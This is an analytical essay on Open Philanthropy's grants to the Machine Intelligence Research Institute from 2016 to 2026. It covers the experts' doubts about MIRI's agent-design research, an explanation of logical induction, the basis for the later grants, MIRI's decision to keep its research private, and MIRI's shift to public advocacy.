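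His first doubt was whether the theory would apply to real machines, and he put the chance that it would at about 25 per cent. He had found no case of anyone using a complete set of axioms to predict, explain or fix a problem in a working AI system. The nearest precedents were AIXI and Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that considers every possible program and favours the simpler ones. Two very accomplished machine-learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work, but MIRI was claiming much more than inspiration. One might be able to describe a neural network as a rough approximation of Solomonoff induction, but he doubted that this would help anyone understand how the network works or why it fails.

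He also thought that a promising theory would have won more support among AI researchers, and the technical advisers' opinion was probably his most important evidence for its lack of support. He decided that MIRI's distance from academia explained only some of the lack of interest. The 2016 reviewers had mostly described the papers' aims accurately, and some had praised Fallenstein and Kumar's paper, which he would not have expected if they had been reacting to MIRI's style. Researchers at the new Berkeley centre had also taken up other topics that MIRI had proposed, such as machines that accept correction.

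Dewey himself gave the best counterexample, MIRI's work on decision theory. He was "pretty sure" that it was a very significant step forward in philosophy, mainly because a very small number of philosophers who had seriously evaluated it thought so. Yet it had won few supporters in the profession, which he blamed on social dynamics and poor communication. He did not excuse the rest of the agenda in the same way because he knew of no comparable group of AI researchers who had examined it closely and admired it. He said he did not know how many strong advocates it would take to change his mind, and that it would depend on who they were and why they were interested.

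Finally, Dewey thought there was about a 75 per cent chance that other research was more promising. He relied heavily on Christiano's idea of training machines to reason as people do. People would demonstrate or approve the individual steps of the machine's reasoning, so it could reach a very harmful decision only through steps that people endorsed. The machine would also learn to recognise unfamiliar situations and consult people before acting. Christiano argued that it would not need to copy human judgement perfectly, because a machine with only the vaguest understanding of people would know that they do not want to be killed, and a roughly right machine would keep asking for guidance and so improve. Dewey was right that this kind of training suited mainstream research, since developers now routinely train language models on human demonstrations and ratings. Its success with today's models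 does not settle whether it will work on machines far more capable than people, which MIRI doubted.

After considering the first two doubts, he gave a 20 per cent chance that a mature version of the theory would significantly help people build safe AI, assuming they had done little other safety research. Allowing for the alternatives lowered this to about 10 per cent, the figure he thought should guide decisions. He kept it that high partly out of respect for MIRI's staff, because he thought it would be wrong to give, say, a 1 per cent chance that their view was closer to the truth than his.

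A reader replied that a 10 per cent chance of being essential to survival would justify employing everybody able to do the work. But Dewey's 10 per cent assumes that the theory reaches maturity, so the chance that any particular grant leads to a safer machine is lower. He also expected Open Philanthropy's current spending on safety research to do most of its good by increasing the number of people who knew both machine learning and the risks, and MIRI's theory attracted few of them. Still, hardly anyone else would fund the theory, and MIRI could use more money straight away. Dewey concluded that MIRI was already about the right size to find out whether the theory mattered, and he was "ambivalent" about paying for MIRI to grow.

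### The replies to Dewey

Soares thought Dewey's summary decent but changed the claim about minor mistakes. He meant mistakes that look small early in the design but later make a system extremely difficult to align with its operators' intentions. He compared them to a decision in the early 1970s about how the C programming language marks the end of a piece of text, which was still a major source of security holes decades later. He did not expect most serious flaws to cause a catastrophe. He thought a flawed machine would most likely either not work or be so obviously misaligned that its makers would not release it. A careful team would then be stuck, because it could see the problem but not solve it in time. This forecast is much less dramatic than the one Karnofsky had attacked in 2012, and it makes the case for early theory easier to accept.

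Soares agreed that AIXI had had little influence, but thought this was because it combined ideas the field already used. He preferred to compare MIRI's work with Bayes's rule for updating probabilities and Pearl's causal models, which AI researchers do use. Another commenter offered an example from software engineering. Programs in which several processes change the same data often fail because the processes interfere with one another or wait for one another forever. Engineers use a special logic to state requirements precisely, such as the requirement that a process asking for a resource will eventually get it. The logic describes only one aspect of the program but helps engineers build that aspect correctly. The commenter suggested that MIRI's theory could be similarly useful even if it never described a whole machine. Dewey called this an interesting comparison.

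Dai, whose comparison with cryptography Karnofsky had quoted in 2012, worried that Christiano's approach looked better than MIRI's only because fewer people had criticised it. He estimated that MIRI's approach had received at least ten times as much online discussion. Christiano answered that his approach was concrete enough for him to write code, which made it easier to criticise, and that MIRI would face some of the same problems. He had elsewhere estimated a chance of about 50 per cent that his overall approach could work, and understood MIRI's answer to be "obviously not". Much of the disagreement over MIRI's research depended on how hard it would be to make the easier methods work, which nobody could test in 2017.

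Dai also objected that all four advisers either had a background in machine learning or favoured an approach based on it, so they might share a blind spot. When Open Philanthropy made a grant to the AI laboratory OpenAI, it did not seem to have consulted comparable sceptics, and two of the four, Christiano and Amodei, worked there. Someone replied that nobody outside MIRI knew its work better than Christiano, who had started from MIRI's approach and moved away from it. Dai then listed others who knew the work well, including Armstrong, Demski and Kosoy.

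By 2020 the participants had still not agreed on what divided them. *Plausible cases for HRAD work*, a LessWrong post summarising the debate over what MIRI calls highly reliable agent design (HRAD), sets out several possible arguments for the work, with objections to each, because it was "not even clear what the disagreement is about".

### How logical induction works

Part of Dewey's evidence came from the 2016 review, when no external reviewer had seen MIRI's strongest result. Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Critch, Soares and Taylor published it that September as *Logical Induction*. Like *Inductive Coherence*, it deals with logical uncertainty.

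The reasoner sets the prices in an imaginary market that opens once a day, and must buy or sell at those prices. Each statement in a formal language has a share, worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 10 cents means that the reasoner gives the statement a 10 per cent probability. Meanwhile, a slow but reliable program proves theorems one after another, and each proof shows what some of the shares are worth.

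A trader is a strategy that turns the history of prices into orders to buy and sell. It counts as efficient if a computer can work out its orders for day n in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Its orders must also change without sudden jumps as prices change.

A trader's success is judged by valuing its cash and shares each day in every way that the theorems proved so far allow. A share in a statement that is still undecided is worth $1 in some of these valuations and nothing in others. The trader exploits the market if the valuations never fall below some fixed limit but rise without limit. The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader can exploit the market, and a reasoner whose prices meet it is called a logical inductor.

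Suppose that on each day n the reasoner charges 20 cents for a share that pays $1 if digit number 10^n of pi is a 7. An efficient trader cannot calculate the digit in time, because the known methods need at least about 10^n steps and the trader's time grows only as a power of n. But it can sell one share, wait until the theorem-proving program has settled that digit, and then sell another. If one digit in ten is a 7, a thousand sales bring in $200 and cost about $100. The trader never has more than one unsettled bet, which can lose at most 80 cents, so its possible losses stay limited while its profits keep growing. The criterion rules this out, so the price cannot stay at 20 cents. If the price stayed at 5 cents, a buyer could profit in the same way. The price must therefore settle at 10 cents.

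This assumes that the digits look random to every efficient trader. Mathematicians believe that a tenth of pi's digits are 7s but have not proved it. If some efficient method could predict the digits better, a trader would use it and the prices would have to reflect it.

*Inductive Coherence* could not guarantee the 10 per cent, only that the probabilities of the ten possible digits would add up to 1 in the limit. The new criterion also guarantees the sum. If the ten shares together cost $1.10 day after day, and the program has proved that exactly one statement in each set is true, a trader can sell one of each, collect $1.10 and pay out $1. Soares had said that the simple methods for learning from frequencies conflicted with those for respecting logical relationships, but both abilities follow from this one criterion.

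The criterion also handles statements about the reasoner itself, such as the statement that its own price today is below 50 cents. If the price were clearly lower, the statement would be true and traders would profit by buying, and if it were clearly higher, the statement would be false and they would profit by selling. The price therefore settles near 50 cents, much as the 2012 workshop's system had given a probability of exactly one half. Logical inductors also learn to trust their future beliefs more than their present ones, which bears on the agenda's question of how a machine can trust a cleverer successor.

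The paper also gives an algorithm that meets the criterion. Each day it considers more of the possible efficient traders, gives each a limited budget, and combines their orders into those of a single firm. It then searches for prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing, however the undecided statements turn out. Such prices exist because the orders change smoothly as prices change. For example, a trader who buys below 40 cents and sells above it will do nothing at exactly 40 cents. The permitted gain shrinks fast enough each day that the firm's total profit stays below a fixed sum. If any trader could exploit the market, the firm would also make unlimited profits, so no trader can.

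The idea builds on an argument that Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti made in the 1920s and 1930s. They argued that someone whose probabilities break the standard rules will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money, known as a Dutch book. No real reasoner can obey those rules fully, so Garrabrant and his co-authors required only that a reasoner avoid such bets when an efficient program could find them.

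### Its limits, publication and later use

Most of the guarantees do not constrain the prices on any particular day. A logical inductor is still a logical inductor if its prices change on any finite number of days, so the adviser's objection to *Inductive Coherence*, that a machine might be certain of something it had not proved, still applies.

*Logical Induction* openly describes the algorithm's other weaknesses. The algorithm uses its resources inefficiently and has poor bounds on how quickly its probabilities improve. It also cannot choose what to think about, whereas a person with limited time would work on the statements that matter to a decision. The paper calls the algorithm "a theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical account" of logical uncertainty. The paper does not try to answer Dewey's first doubt, which was whether anyone could apply such descriptions to working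 systems.

Outsiders noticed the result, including Scott Aaronson, a well-known theoretical computer scientist. He wrote in his blog post *Stuff That's Happened* that it directly addressed a question his readers had often raised in the comments. The post described the paper but did not review it.

The full paper was about 130 pages long, and by early 2018 no peer-reviewed journal had published it. A much shorter version went through peer review. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) presented the criterion in July 2017 at TARK, a conference on theories of rationality and knowledge, and was included in the proceedings. A commenter on the EA Forum called the conference respectable but not among the best. Acceptance there is a credential, but referees of a short conference paper are unlikely to have checked 130 pages of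 mathematics. The conference took place three months before the grant, but Open Philanthropy did not mention the paper's acceptance among its reasons.

Later writers have mostly used logical induction as a starting point for more theory. *Market Logic I*, a LessWrong post, calls it Garrabrant induction and summarizes it as building a prediction market. It notes that the market produces ordinary probabilities only because its rules assume classical logic, in which every statement is either true or false. Others have compared logical induction with Solomonoff induction, or traced it to defensive forecasting, an earlier technique in which a forecaster chooses predictions that a given betting strategy cannot beat. These uses suggest that the paper contains a fruitful idea, but they are not the practical application Dewey was looking for.

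### The grant of October 2017

Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017) announced $3.75 million over three years, again with no conditions on how MIRI spent it. Beckstead investigated this grant, as he had the 2016 one. MIRI expected to spend most of it on salaries for researchers, research engineers and support staff.

According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), the yearly $1.25 million was half of a conservative estimate of what MIRI could usefully spend each year from 2018 to 2020. MIRI had to be able to raise the other half elsewhere. Open Philanthropy generally avoided paying more than half of an organisation's costs, so that the organisation would not depend on it too heavily. It was open to giving more if MIRI found good uses for the money and enough other donors.

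Open Philanthropy gave two reasons for increasing its support sooner than expected. The main one was a "very positive review" of logical induction by an anonymous machine-learning researcher. The reviewer met three criteria:

- The reviewer was interested in AI safety.
- At least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers considered the reviewer an outstanding researcher.
- The machine-learning community generally held the same opinion.

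Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody who met all three criteria to a comparable extent and was comparably excited about MIRI's technical work. It said it would not generally give any laboratory a similar grant based on one such review alone. This review mattered because it strengthened the 2016 case, which had relied on MIRI's thoughtfulness, shared values, distinctive outlook and early work on the problem.

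It also wrote that "the balance of our technical advisors' opinions and arguments" still left it sceptical of the value of MIRI's research. A narrower claim had become "much more robust", that the research had a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable, given how different it was from other work on AI safety. These views are consistent, because research that will probably be worthless may still be worth funding if it has a small chance of being extremely valuable.

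The other reason was that Open Philanthropy had become less worried about the signal a large grant would send. In 2016 it had made few grants in the field and worried that a large one would look like a strong endorsement of MIRI. By October 2017 it had made several more. This removed a reason for holding back, but it was not evidence that MIRI would use the money well.

The new grant was close to the $1.5 million a year for two years that Open Philanthropy had refused in 2016. It provided $1.25 million a year for three years, so the total was $750,000 higher.

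Under Open Philanthropy's renewal terms, renewal after a year was likely, and funding beyond two years would probably need a stronger, more easily evaluated case. The 2017 grant did not break these terms, but it committed Open Philanthropy to three years of funding after only 14 months. The case was arguably stronger, but it was no easier for outsiders to evaluate, because Open Philanthropy did not publish the review. The 2017 page is also far shorter than its predecessor. One defender thought this reasonable, since the original reasons still stood and only the changes needed explaining.

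The decision does not fit easily with Dewey's ambivalence about funding MIRI's growth. He may have changed his mind, or his colleagues may have given the review more weight than he did. Beckstead had said in 2016 that he tended to favour larger grants than the other decision-makers. But part of Dewey's essay supports the decision. He trusted MIRI's decision theory because a few qualified people had studied it seriously, although the profession had mostly ignored it. In his account, the rest of the agenda lacked such people, but the anonymous reviewer had now studied some of it and judged it favourably.

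### What one enthusiastic reader can show

A funder that asks enough experts about a piece of research is likely to find an enthusiastic one. If each of twelve qualified readers had a 10 per cent chance of being enthusiastic, whatever the research's real value, the chance of finding at least one enthusiast would be 1 − 0.9^12, or 72 per cent. Open Philanthropy used twelve referees in 2016. The 10 per cent is only an illustration, since nobody knows the true rate.

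The review would still be informative if good research excites more readers than bad research does. Suppose valuable work excites 30 per cent of qualified readers and worthless work 10 per cent. If the funder asked one new person, an enthusiastic answer should triple the odds that the work is valuable. If it asked five people and at least one was enthusiastic, the odds should only double, and with twelve people they should rise by a factor of about 1.4. Open Philanthropy did not say how many people it had asked about logical induction, or whether it had chosen this reviewer as someone likely to appreciate the paper. The first criterion, an interest in AI safety, would tend to select sympathetic readers.

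The calculation could also include the twelve referees of 2016. If all of them had been unenthusiastic about the same work, then under the same assumptions their reviews and the one favourable review would together reduce the odds by a factor of almost seven. This overstates the reduction, because most of the twelve read other papers and Christiano was more optimistic than the rest. But it shows how Open Philanthropy could reasonably become more hopeful than it had been in 2016 and still be sceptical overall.

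A defender of the grant can reply that average opinion is a poor guide to unusual research. A reader may be unenthusiastic because the work is bad, but also because it falls outside their field or they have too little time to understand it. Excitement from a reader who has worked through it is harder to explain away, especially if that reader is an outstanding machine-learning researcher with no obvious professional reason to admire a paper on logic. For a funder looking for research that might be extremely valuable, the best-informed opinion can therefore matter more than the typical one. *Hits-based giving* uses similar reasoning. *Daniel Dewey on MIRI's Highly Reliable Agent Design Work*, a LessWrong post, offers a related argument that funders should support research based on different reasonable assumptions, and that no other group was exploring MIRI's assumptions.

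The reply is sound as far as it goes, but enthusiasm alone doesn't show that a reviewer is the best informed. Mistaken theories have also had distinguished admirers, and a funder that followed whichever expert was most excited could justify almost any grant. A funder needs some other reason to trust the enthusiast, ideally an argument that the other reviewers can examine. If the favourable reviewer had pointed out a specific merit that the others had missed, Open Philanthropy would have been right to judge the argument rather than count the reviewers on each side, and it may have done so.

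Outsiders could not check the favourable review. Early in 2018 a philosopher of science wrote to Open Philanthropy to ask how it had evaluated MIRI. It replied that the assessment "was based largely on the expert reviewer's reasoning", and that it did not have permission to share the reviewer's identity or reasoning. Keeping a reviewer anonymous is normal, but in 2016 Open Philanthropy had published most of the critical reviews without names. So donors could read the criticism in detail but had only a one-line summary of the praise that had changed the funder's mind.

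The philosopher argued on the EA Forum that a grant this large needed a panel, because a single reviewer may be biased or have blind spots. She proposed an open call for projects, in which experts would compare the applicants and later years would be funded only if the first years went well. She pointed out that the grant was more than twice the size of the European Research Council's prestigious starting grants, worth about €1.5 million each.

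A defender answered that panels tend to make decisions that are easy to justify rather than good, and that academics might relabel existing work to win money from an open call. Open Philanthropy had already seen signs of such relabelling after the Future of Life Institute's competition. He also thought MIRI's field was too young for anyone to specify in advance what a successful project should achieve. She replied that some standards still apply in a young field, even when people disagree, and that somebody has to explain why one unproven idea deserves money and another does not.

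Her strongest point, which did not depend on panels, was that a second reader with the same three qualifications would have cost little compared with $3.75 million. Under the rates assumed above, a second enthusiastic review would have tripled the odds again, and an unenthusiastic one would have lowered them by about a fifth.

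## Grants after 2017, when MIRI stopped publishing most of its research

After the October 2017 grant, Open Philanthropy made two more grants to MIRI for general support, $2,652,500 in February 2019 and $7,703,750 in February 2020. Together they make up about 70 per cent of everything it had given MIRI by 2022. Open Philanthropy explained them much more briefly than the 2016 grant, and MIRI had by then decided to keep most of its new research private, so other donors had less to read about both MIRI's work and Open Philanthropy's opinion of it.

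### Two larger grants with short explanations

Open Philanthropy's 2019 grant to MIRI was $2,652,500 over two years, including an increase in November 2019. It added to the 2017 grant, which still had about 20 months to run. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*, MIRI planned to spend the money on research, a summer fellows programme, workshops for computer scientists and internships.

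The 2020 grant also covered two years, and MIRI (2020) described it as its largest to date. Together with the second half of the 2019 funding, it provided $4.38 million a year, about 60 per cent of what MIRI expected to spend in 2020 and 2021. According to Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)*, the foundation's share was $6,243,750. The other $1.46 million was to come from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency trading platform BitMEX, who had become a partner in Open Philanthropy's work on the long-term future. Open Philanthropy later ended the partnership and other funders supplied his share, so MIRI received the same amount.

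In 2017 Open Philanthropy had said that it generally avoided paying more than half of an organisation's costs. Without Delo's share, its money would have covered almost exactly half of MIRI's expected budget. It may have applied the limit only to Good Ventures' money, though it did not say so. With Delo's share included, MIRI now depended on Open Philanthropy's recommendation for well over half of its budget.

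Open Philanthropy explained both grants the same way. It saw "the basic pros and cons" much as it had in its earlier write-ups, and a committee had set the amount by combining its members' judgements. It gave no further reasons for the $7.7 million. It used the same wording for grants totalling $7.5 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, so the brevity was not specific to MIRI.

The earlier write-ups contained strong reservations as well as reasons to give. In 2016 Open Philanthropy thought it unlikely that it would still be renewing its support after two or three years without a stronger case for the research, and it made the February 2019 grant two and a half years later. The favourable review of logical induction may have counted as the stronger case, but it concerned a result from 2016, and MIRI had since moved much of its effort to other work. Open Philanthropy did not mention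 any new review in 2019 or 2020, so the public evidence for the $10.4 million it granted in those years was the same evidence it had used for the earlier $4.25 million.

### How the committee set the amounts

Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes the process as an experiment. Open Philanthropy assembled a small group of its own staff and trusted outside advisers who knew the organisations, instead of relying on one programme officer. The members read materials submitted by the organisations and met to discuss them. Each member then divided a fixed budget among the grantees, with the option of saving some for later, and Open Philanthropy averaged the allocations.

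Open Philanthropy averaged committee members' preferred amounts, rather than using majority votes or consensus, to leave room for individual judgement, in keeping with hits-based giving. Suppose four members of a five-person committee would give a group $1 million and the fifth would give it $6 million. The average is $2 million, twice what a majority wanted. If the fifth member wanted to give nothing, the average would be $800,000. An enthusiast can therefore raise a grant much further than a sceptic can lower it, because nobody can vote for less than zero. Open Philanthropy published only the final figures for MIRI, so outsiders cannot tell whether the committee members agreed or whether one or two of them accounted for much of the money.

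Open Philanthropy explained why it needed the committee. It had found it hard to decide how much to give these growing organisations, and hard to understand each one well enough to hold it to account, given how much of its income Open Philanthropy provided. It also thought that individual donors sometimes believed its investigations had been deeper than they were. The 2016 investigation of MIRI had been deep, so a donor who remembered its eight external reviewers and Dewey's 100 hours could easily have assumed that the larger grants had been investigated in a similar way.

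The committee made decisions until February 2022, when Open Philanthropy replaced it with two of its regular teams.

### Why MIRI kept its research private

MIRI had begun a new line of research in 2017, while continuing its Agent Foundations research. Most modern AI systems learn by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's internal numbers a little at a time to reduce its errors, and even the people who train the network do not fully understand the result. MIRI hoped to find another way to build powerful systems, whose reasoning people could follow from the start. The new research involved writing software, so MIRI could use good engineers as well as the rare kind of mathematician it had always looked for.

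In MIRI's *2018 Update*, published in November 2018, Soares said that MIRI would not release the technical details soon. He predicted that people who were not excited by logical induction would probably not be excited by the new work, and that most people outside MIRI would see no practical use in it. MIRI judged its progress by what he called deconfusion, which meant becoming able to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. He admitted that the evidence for such progress was, for the moment, mostly abstract argument.

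Under the new policy, MIRI would keep a result internal unless it explicitly decided to release it, usually because it expected a specific benefit for safety. Soares was worried, among other things, that MIRI's ideas might help people build dangerous machines. He compared interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound, so the user knows how large the rounding error can be. It makes a calculation more trustworthy but never faster, so publishing it could not speed up AI. Probability theory turned out to be central to the development of machine learning. Soares thought that learning how to build safe machines might be like either of them, and that nobody could tell which in advance. The institute's representatives had given Karnofsky much the same reason in 2011 for being wary of commercial products.

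Soares also said that MIRI's researchers were holding back from ideas whose consequences they had not had time to think through, and that they reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone knew that nothing would leave the room. He thought that explaining unfinished ideas took time and helped few people. He gave the example of Michael Faraday, who filled hundreds of pages of notebooks with intuitions about electromagnetism that James Clerk Maxwell later expressed in a few equations. In his view, most scientists lost little by waiting for Maxwell. The comparison assumes that MIRI's notes would one day yield equations, which only someone who had read them could judge.

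Soares said he expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would get less criticism from outside researchers and find it harder to recruit people, and donors would find it harder to know whether the work deserved support. These drawbacks had kept MIRI from adopting the policy years earlier. It could do so now partly because money had become less of a constraint. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant presumably helped with that, making it easier for MIRI to stop showing donors its work.

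He also apologised for the papers he had written for academic publication. He knew of no AI venue for a result whose main merit was making people slightly less confused, and he thought his papers had explained badly what had originally confused him. Some of the 2016 reviewers had made a similar complaint.

### What referees could still read

MIRI continued to publish some theory. According to MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), its most interesting public work that year was Garrabrant's Cartesian frames and the infra-Bayesianism of Kosoy and Alex Appel. The usual model of an agent fixes the boundary between the agent and its surroundings, while in Garrabrant's framework the boundary depends on how one divides up a situation. Infra-Bayesianism deals with a reasoner whose list of possible worlds may not include the real one. One of Open Philanthropy's advisers had asked for something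 close to this in 2016.

Kosoy and Appel also published a paper on optimal estimators in the *Journal of Applied Logics*. It appears to be a later version of the draft that received "very mixed" reviews in 2016.

These publications would have given a new panel of referees plenty to review, but MIRI warned that its public work was "unrepresentative of our research as a whole". A panel could have assessed Cartesian frames thoroughly without learning anything about MIRI's largest project.

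The committee may have arranged a confidential review of MIRI's private research, like the one of logical induction in 2016, and the materials that MIRI submitted may have described that research. Open Philanthropy did not say whether anyone outside MIRI had examined it.

### What became of the new research

In December 2019 MIRI said it was making steady progress on the new research but was disappointed with the concrete results. Open Philanthropy made its largest grant to MIRI two months later. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the private work he had been most excited about had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it their main focus. They thought progress had been too slow, given how soon AGI might arrive. Some staff left MIRI, some tried to rescue the research and others moved to different projects.

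Soares was unsure whether the work had failed because of MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the problem or a flaw in the theory. Because the work was secret, outsiders could not help him decide, and other researchers could not learn which ideas had failed.

The referees of 2016 had reviewed Agent Foundations papers, and MIRI gave up on a different project, so that project's failure does not show the referees were right. A single failure also does not discredit hits-based giving. MIRI reported the failure itself, when hardly anyone else could have noticed it.

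MIRI began to scale back its programme in late 2020 and 2021. MIRI (2024) concluded that alignment research, both its own and the whole field's, had "gone far too slowly to prevent disaster".

### Deep learning and the advisers' condition

The technical advisers had agreed in 2016 that MIRI's theoretical work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years (by 2036). The part of that condition about deep learning now looks close to being met. Deep learning produced today's leading systems, and in 2026 MIRI itself drew attention to an internal OpenAI model that had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry on its own. It is still unclear whether such systems will be transformative by 2036.

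MIRI had accepted part of the advisers' reasoning. Soares wrote in 2018 that if deep learning was already on the brink of AGI, most of the value of MIRI's research would have to come from applying it directly to deep-learning systems. But he thought a machine built on deep learning would be too opaque to make safe in practice. On that view, the success of deep learning makes a theory of reasoning harder to apply, but lacking one is still just as dangerous.

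In an EA Forum comment on MIRI's 2025 fundraising appeal, one reader complained that Yudkowsky had long doubted neural networks and had changed his mind without explaining how this affected his argument. A MIRI employee, giving a personal view, replied that the choice of technology had never been central, because Yudkowsky expected any sufficiently capable machine to be very hard to make safe. This is a fair defence of MIRI's warnings, but a weaker one of the research begun in 2017, which was a bet that people could find a better foundation than gradient descent in time to use it.

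### Public warnings and present funding

In January 2024 MIRI announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. It wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI more capable than people. This reversed the position Soares had taken in 2018, when he insisted that MIRI's work was not outreach, which he thought other groups were already doing. Several readers on the EA Forum welcomed the change, but one predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and would discourage people from doing technical research.

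Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in 2025 and reached number 7 on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. According to MIRI (2025), members of the US Congress said the book had influenced their thinking, though MIRI thought it too early to judge its effect with confidence. MIRI now has a communications team and a governance team, which has drafted an international agreement to stop the race to build superintelligent AI. It still supports "a small amount" of its own alignment research. It planned to spend about $8 million in 2026, including $2.3 million listed under research that was mostly for governance.

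The new work is closer to the early writing on value alignment that Open Philanthropy had wanted to reward in 2016. It also depends on diplomacy, which Open Philanthropy had found lacking in MIRI's dealings with AI researchers. A better reception from the public would not address that criticism.

MIRI did not know whether the donors who had funded its research would also fund its new work. In December 2025 it held its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million. Its reserves would otherwise have fallen to $10 million, and it wanted enough to cover two years' costs. One reader on the Forum asked for a list of recent outputs and what each had cost. A MIRI employee answered that MIRI wanted the freedom to try unusual things without justifying each one at length, and that donors who wanted to fund a specific, known product should give it less. When asked how past projects might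 help outsiders judge future ones, the employee could not offer much, because MIRI intended to try things it had never done before.

MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that about 350 donors gave $1.8 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had also supported MIRI's research in 2020, added $1.6 million in matching money. Early in 2026 an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million, and Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million, more than any single Open Philanthropy grant to MIRI. The new money roughly tripled MIRI's reserves.

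MIRI's accounts of its funding from 2024 to 2026 mention no new grant from Open Philanthropy, or from Coefficient Giving, as it is now called. But Moskovitz's $10 million gift has much the same origin as Open Philanthropy's grants. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* reports that the fortune of Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, has supplied most of Coefficient Giving's funds. Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* reports that the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, has no staff of its own and works closely with Coefficient Giving. MIRI thanked Moskovitz by name but did not say whether the $10 million came through the foundation, whether Coefficient Giving had advised on it, or why he gave it.

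## How the funder's judgement served as a credential

Open Philanthropy's support could have served MIRI as a credential. Donors might read the size of a grant as a rating, or trust the published review as they would trust a journal's. They might also ask people around the funder directly and rely on their opinions. Some donors had been asking GiveWell for its opinion of the institute since 2010, long before the first grant.

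### Reading the size of a grant

Open Philanthropy expected people to read its grants as ratings. It chose the size of its 2016 grant partly as a signal, and later said it had kept the grant smaller partly because it feared signalling too much.

In its autumn appeal, MIRI (2016) listed Open Philanthropy's $500,000 grant as one of three major developments from the previous three weeks, along with the logical induction paper and Open Philanthropy's support for the new centre at Berkeley. MIRI was more careful when it appealed to effective altruists, repeating its caution about the grant and describing some of the disagreements.

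The size of the grant was a confusing signal. It was the largest MIRI had ever received, but Open Philanthropy recommended more than $100 million of grants in 2016, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017* (2017), and MIRI's grant was less than 0.5 per cent of that.

The grant also led to an independent audit of MIRI's accounts, a conventional credential. California law requires such an audit for charities that raise more than $2 million in a year. MIRI raised $2,285,200 in 2016, but would have raised only about $1.79 million without Open Philanthropy's money.

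The sceptic who lost his bet with Shulman is the clearest case of an outsider accepting the funder's judgement. He later wrote, half in jest, that MIRI must be doing better than he had thought. He could not read the favourable review of logical induction, so he had little evidence except the funder's word.

### What other donors gave

If Open Philanthropy's support worked as a credential, other donors should have given more after 2016 and 2017. MIRI's income did rise steeply, but the total is misleading. The author calculated the last column below.

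| Year | Total raised | From Open Philanthropy | In cryptocurrency | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $1.58 million | none directly | no separate figure | $1.58 million |
| 2016 | $2.29 million | $0.5 million | no separate figure | $1.79 million |
| 2017 | $5.85 million | $1.25 million | about $2.46 million | about $2.14 million |

Other income, including $300,000 that Blake Borgeson gave before MIRI announced the grant, grew by about 13 per cent in 2016. Without his gift, it would have fallen by about 6 per cent, although removing a large gift from only one of the two years is slightly unfair. Donors from 2015 gave 89 per cent as much in 2016 as they had the year before, compared with a typical 46 per cent for American charities, and the number of donors rose from 491 to 571. Some of this giving came before Open Philanthropy published its reservations in September, so it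 only partly shows how donors reacted to them.

The larger rise came in 2017. According to MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018), cryptocurrency made up about 42 per cent of the year's income. An anonymous donor gave $1.01 million in ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, and Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's inventor, gave $764,970. Christian Calderon gave $367,575 in bitcoin, and three professional poker players gave $295,899. MIRI attributed these gifts to that year's boom in cryptocurrency prices.

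Without the cryptocurrency and Open Philanthropy's instalment, income rose by about 20 per cent. The endorsement may explain some of that, but so may growing interest in AI or MIRI's new efforts to help foreign donors give tax-efficiently. The true rise may be slightly higher, because the 2016 figure could include some cryptocurrency.

A credential also cannot easily explain why cryptocurrency holders chose MIRI. In 2013, a year after GiveWell declined to recommend the institute, a third of its contributions came from Jed McCaleb's single gift of the cryptocurrency Ripple. Some cryptocurrency holders evidently favoured MIRI before any evaluator did.

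The grant may have helped in a more practical way. In *MIRI 2017 fundraiser and strategy update* (2017), MIRI told donors that it hoped to hire about ten researchers in two years and raise its budget from $1.9 million to $3.5 million by 2019. Its reserves and Open Philanthropy's next $1.25 million would leave it with enough money for about nine months at the start of 2019. Donors who read this learned that a large funder had committed for three years and that their own gifts would pay for growth, which could reassure them even if they had no opinion about logical induction.

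MIRI's share of the field's spending fell between 2014 and 2017, so it shows no sign of a general rush to fund MIRI. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a guest post on AI Impacts, estimates total spending on AI safety at $1.75 million in 2014, $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016, and forecasts $10.5 million for 2017. Based on MIRI's budgets and actual spending, its share in those years was about 54, 50, 27 and 20 per cent. It was still the largest research group, with seven research fellows at the end of 2016.

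Most of the decline came in 2016, when university teams began to spend the Future of Life Institute's grants and companies hired safety researchers, so Open Philanthropy's verdict on MIRI cannot have caused it. The estimates are also rough. They assume that each industry researcher cost $300,000 a year, which inflates the companies' share, and they leave out related work by computer scientists who did not see themselves as working on AI safety.

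### A published review in place of peer review

MIRI treated Open Philanthropy partly as an academic referee. In mid-2015 MIRI said it was looking for ways to get independent researchers to give public feedback on its agenda and early results. Its review of 2016 still listed this goal, then described Open Philanthropy's investigation. MIRI called the investigation's reviews "generally quite critical" and hoped to make its case better in later discussions.

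But referees who publish their criticisms help sceptics as well as supporters. The 2016 explanation became the main text for people who doubted MIRI. Open Philanthropy wrote in its first lines that it had made the grant "despite our strong reservations about MIRI's research", and the sceptic on the EA Forum used its reasons to argue that donors should hold back. Grants from public agencies rarely give sceptics such material, because the agencies keep the reviews confidential and outsiders see only that the applicant won.

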